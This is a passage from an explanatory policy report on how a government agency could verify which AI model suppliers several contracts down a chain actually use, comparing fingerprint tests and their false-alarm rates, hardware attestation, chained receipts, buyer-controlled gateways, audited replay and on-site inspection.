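| 5 | 4 | 10 | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 8% |

Nobody knows which row applies to defence suppliers. In markets where substitution seems common, a mismatch is more likely to reflect a real substitution. Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints at six resale platforms, and the CISPA audit of unofficial resellers flagged 11 of 24.

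A pass is more informative than an alarm when use is rare. In the example, about two of the 972 suppliers that passed would be using the model, so a pass would lower the chance that a given supplier is using it from 2% to about 0.25%.

The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain. Stemma's main benchmark had 672 unrelated pairs of models, so a 1% rate means six or seven mistakes, and a small change in the models chosen could alter the rate. If the true rate among real suppliers were 3%, the agency would have about 29 false alarms, and only 37% of its alarms would be correct.

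Testing for many models at once increases false alarms. Suppose a government laboratory builds a fingerprint for each of 25 restricted models, and each test independently has a 1% false-alarm rate. An honest supplier has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of passing every test, and so a 22% chance of at least one false alarm. Among 980 honest suppliers, about 218 would be flagged. The real total would probably be lower, because tests for closely related models would tend to flag the same honest suppliers. Bringing the overall rate back to 1% would require each test to wrongly flag only about one honest supplier in 2,500, and a benchmark with 672 unrelated pairs is too small to show whether a test is that accurate.

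### Results that change on retesting

Repeating a test removes some errors. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 by comparing their answers to factual and reasoning questions with the official services' answers. They repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of reseller and model. The test flagged nine combinations both times, five only the first time, two only the second time, and 19 neither time.

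Some of those seven changes may have occurred because the model really changed. At one reseller, GPT-6 Astra began giving answers that suggested older knowledge, such as saying that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded. Others were small differences that crossed the threshold for a flag. The team didn't run the same repeat test on the official services alone, so it can't say how often a flag changes when the service stays the same.

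A reseller can fail a test repeatedly for innocent reasons. One failed both times, but its replies referred to disabled tools, which suggests it gave the model instructions meant for a coding program. At another, the difference disappeared when Wu and colleagues left out questions the model had refused to answer. They therefore describe their results as differences in behaviour and don't name the model behind any of them.

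Repeating the test also can't correct an error that comes from the models themselves. If an honest vendor's model happens to share many of R1's mistakes, it will still share them when the test is run again. An independent check has to use a different kind of evidence.

### Long, edited and mixed output

Outside tests usually start with a short question in a new conversation. Real services often work with much more text, which changes how a model answers. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, asked models for random digits at the start of a conversation and again after several turns of conversation. Gemma's most common digit changed from 3 (94% of answers) to 7 (77%). When the reference answers came from new conversations, a standard equality test wrongly rejected the genuine model in at least 55% of trials for all nine models.

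The remedy is to give the trusted copy the same preceding text. With references made this way, at about the same time as the conversations being tested, Tian's test had a false-alarm rate of 5.6% on two closed models. In an earlier run that collected the references two to four days late, it rejected three of 24 honest conversations. The summariser's vendor could apply this remedy but its customers couldn't, because the preceding text includes the vendor's hidden instructions as well as a forty-page report.

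Vendors also edit what a model writes, often for legitimate reasons. A program may shorten the text or put it into a standard form, and a second model may translate it. The original model's fingerprints in the wording then become fainter, or the wording points to the translating model instead.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, tested how well a hidden statistical mark survives editing when it is placed in the short summary of reasoning that a model shows beside its answer. At a 1% false-alarm rate, detection stayed at 99.5% or better when they reordered sentences or deleted words. Translating the summary into another language and back cut detection to 79% on average and 57% in the worst case. The method also requires the supplier's cooperation, and it marks only the summary, so the answer itself could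 come from another model.

Outside tests can also miss a restricted model that handles only a small share of requests. A vendor might use Llama for most reports and R1 for the few that Llama handles badly. If those make up 1% of the total, a sample of 200 contains about two of them, well below the five to eight odd replies that API-TAIL tolerates. KBF's method for mixed services detected the mixture 95% of the time only once the substitute answered between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on the pair of models. A total ban is therefore much stricter than these tests can enforce. A tester would do better to send the kinds of report that might go to another model, such as very long ones or ones with photographs.

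Sometimes the buyer can't send prompts to the vendor's model. The prime contractor may receive only a monthly file of finished summaries, and an engineer who used Claude delivers only code. A text classifier can still examine the file, but the buyer can't choose prompts that would help identify the model, and the text already includes the vendor's edits. The contract could require a test connection, but this would help only if it reached the same model the vendor uses for its daily work.

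Deliberate evasion can weaken any of these tests, and Stemma's published rates assume that nobody is attempting it.

### What a positive result should trigger

In the example with 28 flagged suppliers, ending every flagged contract would punish ten honest companies, while ignoring the results would leave 18 users of a banned model in place. Asking for more evidence does much less harm than either mistake. It also fits Zhang and colleagues' warning about relying on a Stemma score alone and Fang and colleagues' description of KBF as a screening method.

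The contractor should first repeat the test under the same conditions, as Wu and colleagues advise. It should keep the prompts, settings and replies so that the supplier can challenge the result. If the flag remains, the contractor can ask the supplier to name the model and the host, then ask the host for the digest of the file it loads or for access to inspect the weights.

A little more evidence can settle many cases. The odds that a flagged supplier in the example uses R1 are about 1.8 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers using R1 are ten times as likely as honest ones to refuse to identify their host. A refusal would then raise the odds to about 18 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. If honest suppliers often refuse too, because they regard the host's name as a trade secret, a refusal would raise the odds much less.

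The federal clauses complicate this sequence because they give a contractor three business days to report covered use after finding it, and it is unclear whether a statistical match counts as finding it. The government could treat a match as a reason to inquire, set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for the inquiry, and start the three-day clock when the supplier admits the use or an inspection confirms it. In the meantime, the agency could stop sending its most sensitive reports to the service. Without such a rule, a cautious contractor would report every alarm, including the ten false ones, and a less cautious one might decide not to test.

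## Whether technical proof can reach a model the buyer never contacts

Most of the evidence that could settle a suspicious test result is on the host's machines at tier four. A host with suitable chips can sign a report of which weights it loaded, but only the vendor has a contract with the host. The agency that wants to know which model wrote its summaries is three contracts further up and has never sent a request to those machines.

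Suppose everything goes well at the bottom of the vehicle-records chain. The host runs an approved Llama model in a confidential virtual machine, and the vendor checks the signed report and finds that everything matches. Each link between that report and the agency still leaves a question open:

| Link | What the evidence settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Host to vendor | The host loaded the approved Llama | Whether another model also worked on the inspection reports |
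| Vendor to subcontractor | The vendor saw a valid report | Whether the summary it sells is the one Llama wrote |
| Subcontractor to prime contractor | The summaries came from Llama | Whether an engineer used Claude to write the software around them |
| Prime contractor to agency | The agency has all the records | Whether it can repeat the computation without the weights, instructions and seeds |

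### Other models on the same reports

A ban on R1 means that nobody may run R1 on the agency's inspection reports. The host's evidence shows only that Llama ran on one machine. The vendor could have R1 list the main defects in a report and then give that list to Llama along with the report, and Llama's records would still be valid. A cryptographic proof has the same limit. Song describes the proof in *FlashProve-Next* as showing that the host possesses a computation consistent with the promised model, not which chips did what.

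Researchers studying AI treaties have worked on how to prove non-use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how rival states could check each other's data centres, and distinguishes rules that require a computation from rules that forbid one. If a company promises to serve the model a customer paid for, an inspector only has to confirm that the company's account of its computations is accurate. To enforce a prohibition, the inspector must also establish that known data centres did nothing undeclared and that no hidden ones exist.

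A signed record for each summary would stop R1 from writing the final text, but not from contributing to what Llama reads.

Blocking outbound connections goes further. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a relay for AI requests that runs in a measured environment, where the chip records the software in a signed report. The relay can send readable text only to destinations fixed in that software, and the customer's computer releases the text only after checking the signed report. A vendor could run its whole summarising program this way, with the attested Llama server as the only destination. If the subcontractor encrypted each inspection report so that only this environment could read it, nobody at the vendor or the host could give the text to another model.

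Of these methods, this one comes closest to proving non-use, but it covers only what happens after encryption. The subcontractor keeps readable copies in the records system, so the agency would still have to trust the subcontractor. The method also fixes only the address the data is sent to. Xie and colleagues assume that the AI provider there is honest, so the Llama server would need its own attestation. All attestation is weaker when an untrusted operator has physical access to the machine.

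Someone would also have to check that the vendor's program doesn't contain a small model of its own. If the vendor won't show its code, Imamura's audit certificates could help. A protected environment compiles the secret code and issues a second certificate, which links the audited code to the running program.

A different approach is to account for everything a machine does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how a data centre could add up its verified uses and compare the total with what its chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, there was no room for a violation. The method is meant for large training runs and suits the summariser badly. In an invented example, a server can process a billion word fragments a day, and the host can account for 90% of that. The agency's 10,000 reports a month come to about 8.3 million fragments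 a day, so the unexplained 10% could hold 12 times the agency's workload.

Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for months, and they warn that smaller deployments could go undetected within the error of power meters and similar sensors. An honest operator's declaration can also differ from actual use. A training run declared at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. The host may also run R1 lawfully for other customers, in which case finding R1 in the total would prove nothing unless those customers let an inspector see their work.

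*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that records digests of all the data entering or leaving a data centre, so that the operator can later be made to explain any of it. The device can't prevent undeclared work, so the aim is to keep the results from getting out. The plan depends on physical monitoring of the building, and nobody has yet validated a working device. Rival states might accept that burden to make a treaty possible, but it is out of proportion to a contract for maintenance records.

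### Passing evidence up the chain

In ordinary attestation, one party asks for proof and another provides it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, calls attestation across a chain of several parties an open problem and reports that no current hardware natively supports it. The subcontractor can rely on the vendor's check of the host only if the vendor checked properly and reports the result honestly.

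The subcontractor and the agency therefore need evidence they can check without having been present when the model ran. Chantasantitam and colleagues require this in their design, where one party starts the session and another can verify the result without taking part. In the vehicle-records chain, the vendor would start the session and the agency would verify the result. Bicakci's signed records of grant evaluations serve the same purpose, since an appeals board can check them long after the model has run.

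But the vendor adds its own instructions before passing the inspection report to the host, and it shortens Llama's draft before selling the summary. Either change produces a different digest, so the agency can't match what it sent and received with what the host's chip signed.

Chained receipts address this by recording each change. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), every trusted company that alters a request or a reply signs a statement linking the digest of what it received to the digest of what it passed on. Here is how that would look for one summary, with letters standing for digests:

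| Who signs | Received | Action | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Inspection report A | Added its instructions | Request B |
| Host's chip | Request B | Ran the approved Llama | Draft C |
| Vendor | Draft C | Shortened it | Summary D |
| Subcontractor | Summary D | Filed it in the records system | Record E |

The agency computes the digest of the record it received, confirms that it is E, and follows the receipts back to Llama and to the report it sent. To make the links hard to alter, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) puts earlier signatures inside later ones:

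σ = Sign(H(π, σ_in, σ_M, y))

Here π is the instructions, σ_in and σ_M are signed statements about the inputs and the model, y is the output and H computes a digest. If anyone changes an input or the model, this signature and everything derived from it become invalid.

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) adapts the idea to separate companies with no common authority. Each company signs a digest of what it released, and both companies sign each handoff. In two simpler designs that needed only the vendor's signature, a thief who had stolen the vendor's signing key could attach a summary to a job that the subcontractor had never assigned. The double-signature design rejected the forgery. In a trial across three Amazon data-centre zones, all 1,000 valid chains passed, and each took about 4 milliseconds to create and 5 to check, not counting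 encryption in transit or the model's own time.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) uses similar two-party handoffs for billing, so that a customer's signed authorisation stays with each request through to the charge. An agency could use such records to check whether the host billed for all its reports.

Most receipts come from the companies under suspicion, which weakens them as evidence. Song rejects them for this reason, and Guan says that AEX doesn't prove which weights ran. Liu and Yu assume that each company's software truthfully signs what it released, and two colluding companies can defeat their scheme.

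In the table, only the host's line has a chip's signature. The vendor could write summary D with R1 and sign a statement that it had only shortened draft C. The digests wouldn't reveal this, because even an honest edit produces an unrelated digest. The agency should ask for the draft and compare the two texts. If the summary mentions a cracked axle and the draft doesn't, the vendor would have to explain where that detail came from. The vendor could also run its editing program in a measured environment, so that a chip would sign the line for the edit too.

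Receipts work better with suppliers that aren't hiding anything. A vendor that doesn't know which model it uses would have a blank line to fill in, and a vendor that hasn't checked would have to sign a claim about each summary instead of one form a year.

Few buyers could assemble such a chain today. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed what Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer their customers and found that none provided attestation through its ordinary model service or issued a certificate with each output. Ansari estimates that attested services are two to three years away and certificates five to ten. The technology for attestation already exists, so the delay there comes from companies' product decisions. The review did not cover Microsoft's Azure, which does offer a language model inside confidential machines.

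### Work finished before delivery

Suppose an engineer at the subcontractor had Claude write part of the records system last spring, and a colleague used R1 to translate a German repair manual that the system now displays. The agency receives the code and text, and no restricted model runs when a mechanic uses the system. Nobody can now prove which models the two employees used, because a chip signs a report about software it is running at the time, and a cryptographic proof needs details of the original computation, which nobody kept.

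A contractor can do more about future work. It could require programmers to work in a controlled environment that connects only to approved models, and keep a signed record of each change to the code. Liu and Yu mention in-toto, an existing tool that checks whether software went through a series of steps agreed in advance. The contractor could make the choice of AI tool one of those steps.

This would stop an engineer who opens Claude out of habit, because the connection would fail, but not one who asks Claude on a phone and types in the answer. It also can't cover code that predates the contract, and a records system may include dozens of older software libraries from other companies.

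To check past work, an outside auditor can examine records such as invoices, saved conversations and coding tool logs instead of the work itself. For Claude, the subcontractor could also let the auditor see Anthropic's records of its account. If the translator ran R1 on an office computer, the model file may have been the only trace, and deleting it takes seconds. The best remaining evidence would be the translator's own answer, so certification is more useful here than any technical proof.

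### Replay by a distant buyer

An agency with a complete set of receipts might still want to replay a computation, in case the host forged its attestation report. But Song points out that a customer of a closed service lacks the weights, full prompt and seed needed for a replay. An agency four contracts away has the same problem. Even if the model is an openly available Llama, the agency would still need the instructions from the vendor and the seed and settings from the host.

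Hosts process several requests together in a batch, and replaying one request exactly can also require the whole batch, including other customers' text. Baker and colleagues explain that in models made of many specialised parts, the part that handles a request can depend on what else is in the batch. They think hosts could remove this and the other obstacles, for example by recording batches and seeds and using whole-number arithmetic. But the host would have to set up its service that way before the agency asked.

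A third-party auditor is the most practical remedy:

1. The vendor and the host keep each request, reply, seed and group of settings for 30 days, and send the agency a digest of each set.
2. Once the agency has the digests, it picks some at random.
3. The auditor receives the records behind them, confirms that they match the digests, and repeats the computations on its own copy of the model.
4. The auditor tells the agency only which replies matched.

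The vendor's instructions stay with the auditor. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that storage would cost about 0.01% as much as running the model. If the agency chooses the sample, a supplier can't show only its good results.

Suppose the auditor replays 200 of the month's 10,000 summaries and can recognise every one that R1 wrote. If R1 wrote 2% of the 10,000, the chance of catching at least one is about 98% (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If R1 wrote only ten, the chance falls to about 18%.

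The subcontractor might prefer a check it can run without an auditor or a GPU. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the host commits to the internal numbers of its computation and the customer tests some of them. With LLaMA2, an older Meta model, this added 0.97% to the host's running time, and the customer's check took 0.12% of that time. But a trusted party has to publish the model and some set-up data first, so the method doesn't suit secret weights. Baser and colleagues also caution that the cryptographic checks alone "do not establish provenance". The chance of catching a wrong answer depends on which parts of the computation the customer tests.

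### A gateway that the buyer controls

The agency could set up its own gateway, a program that passes requests to AI models, and require the vendor to send every request containing the agency's data through it. The agency would then decide which models could answer those requests, rather than wait for evidence to come up the supply chain. The vendor would keep its software and instructions, and a commercial host would still run the model.

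Wang and Tian (2026), in *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference*, built a gateway that enforces such a decision. The customer writes a machine-readable contract listing the permitted routes, each with a provider, model, account and web address. The contract also specifies which routes may come first, which failures allow a switch to another route, and how many attempts are allowed, and it includes a digest of the agreed prices. The gateway permits only what both the contract and its operator's own policy allow.

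The rules on switching matter because gateways often move a request to another model when the first is unavailable. A vendor that honestly chose Llama might not notice that a Chinese model had answered during an outage. Suppose the agency's contract requires requests to start with Llama at Host A and allows Llama at Host B only after a timeout:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Host A answers | Accepted |
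| Host A times out and Host B answers | Accepted |
| The request goes straight to Host B | Rejected, because it must start at Host A |
| Host A returns a permanent error and Host B answers | Rejected, because only a timeout allows the switch |
| Host A times out and Host B answers from an unlisted address | Rejected, because the address is part of the route |

The gateway signs a record of the route at the end of each request. It handles the text inside a measured environment that its operator can't read, so the agency could enforce its list without seeing the vendor's secret instructions. In tests, the added delay was usually under half a millisecond. A prototype on Amazon's cloud completed 30 live requests, which shows that the design works but not how it would perform with thousands of users.

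Wang and Tian's gateway doesn't check which model the host runs. If Host A runs R1 under Llama's name, the signed record will still list Llama. But a gateway connects directly to the host, so the agency could add that check. Its gateway would send its own nonce, read the attestation report and hold back the text until the digest matched an approved model. The agency would then be like a direct customer, and nobody would have to pass the host's report through three other companies. Where a buyer can insist on a gateway, it is better than a chain of receipts.

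The vendor could still bypass the gateway, because it has the inspection reports in readable form. The agency could require a gateway record for every summary and compare the draft with the delivered text. Better still, the vendor could run its program in a measured environment whose only exit is the gateway. The agency could then verify a model at tier four about as well as one it had bought directly, though it would still depend on the chips and on the subcontractor's handling of the reports.

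Vendors have to adapt their software to use a gateway, and if the gateway fails, the summaries stop. A vendor with 20 government customers might have to connect to 20 gateways, so a shared government gateway would make more sense than one for each agency. A prime contractor could route requests from its programmers' coding tools through the same gateway, which would cover new work on company computers.

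### Suppliers' reasons to refuse

A large cloud company has a weak case for refusing attestation as too burdensome, since a well-configured machine loses only a few per cent of its speed. A small host with older chips has a better case because it would have to replace them. So does a host that uses Google's or Amazon's own AI chips, which attestation for confidential GPUs doesn't cover. The agency could accept audited replay from these hosts instead. Any host could reasonably refuse to produce a cryptographic proof for every summary, because that still takes too much computing.

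When a check would expose trade secrets, changing the method is often better than abandoning the check. Imamura's certificates keep code and weights secret, and an auditor or a sealed gateway can protect the vendor's instructions. The vendor's commercial relationships are harder to protect, because a chain of receipts would reveal the host's name to customers, who might then buy from the host directly. The vendor could encrypt the name so that only the agency could read it.

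Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear inspections, the inspecting side can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or the agreement can make refusal itself a violation. The second approach works better with AI suppliers, because honest ones have many reasons to refuse. A contract could require evidence of the model's identity and treat missing evidence as a failure to deliver, without accusing anyone of using R1.

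The agency would also need enough bargaining power to get that term into contracts further down the supply chain. If Ansari is right that product decisions are the obstacle, a large buyer such as the Pentagon might persuade the big cloud companies to offer attestation, but a subcontractor with one subscription couldn't.

### On-site inspection

If the records conflict or a supplier won't provide them, the agency can send people to look. Baker and colleagues recommend escalating gradually, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation of particular sites or staff, and then to more intrusive access. At the vendor and the host, inspectors could:

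- compare the list of machines and cloud accounts with invoices
- compute the digests of model files and run lineage tests on the weights
- trace a few delivered summaries through the logs to the machine that wrote them
- interview engineers separately and compare their answers

Interviews can reveal things no remote check would find, such as a second server that isn't on the list. Inspectors can also ask about code and translations from months earlier.

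Inspectors see only the premises and accounts they know about. With a week's notice, a vendor could delete R1 or move it to a rented server. Surprise visits would help, but a host with hundreds of customers has good reason to refuse them. Every contract in the chain from the agency to the host would also need a right of inspection, which the federal clauses don't require.

Inspectors also depend on people being willing to talk. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower programmes among the simplest methods to introduce, but doubt that they would be reliable for small deployments, which need few people. A small vendor with one server may need only two people who know about R1. If each has an independent 10% chance of revealing it within a year, the agency has a 19% chance of finding out, compared with 65% if ten people know.

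Visits are expensive, so the agency would do best to save them for its most sensitive contracts and for suppliers that a cheaper check has already flagged. Ansari found no technical mechanism adequate against a company backed by a state's resources. Most suppliers have no such backing, but an agency with reason to fear that one does should run the model itself.

### How the checks compare

This table covers the three kinds of use and three kinds of supplier. An unaware supplier doesn't know which model it uses, a careless one hasn't tried to find out, and a concealing one hides it. The table assumes the buyer has the contract rights each check needs.

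| Kind of use | Certification | Outside tests | Technical proof | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the delivered product, such as R1 writing summaries | Careless suppliers may find it once they have to ask. Unaware ones find it only if the host answers truthfully. Concealing ones will lie. | Can detect a model that handles many requests, for unaware and careless suppliers. Concealing ones may evade the test. | Identifies the model behind each summary for any supplier whose host takes part. Rules out a second model only where the text stays sealed. | Finds models on the machines inspectors can reach. Concealing suppliers may use others. |
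| Used to perform the contract, such as Claude writing code | The main check for unaware and careless suppliers, if they ask their engineers. Concealing ones will lie. | Usually finds nothing, unless an AI agent connects to the buyer's systems. | Finds nothing about past work. Can cover new work in a controlled environment, unless someone works outside it. | Finds accounts, logs and witnesses for unaware and careless suppliers. Finds concealing ones only if traces remain or someone talks. |
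| Unrelated business, such as Claude writing advertising copy | Reveals it if the form asks, though current federal clauses allow it. | Finds nothing. | Finds nothing. | Invoices and accounts reveal it for most suppliers, but may not separate it from contract work. |
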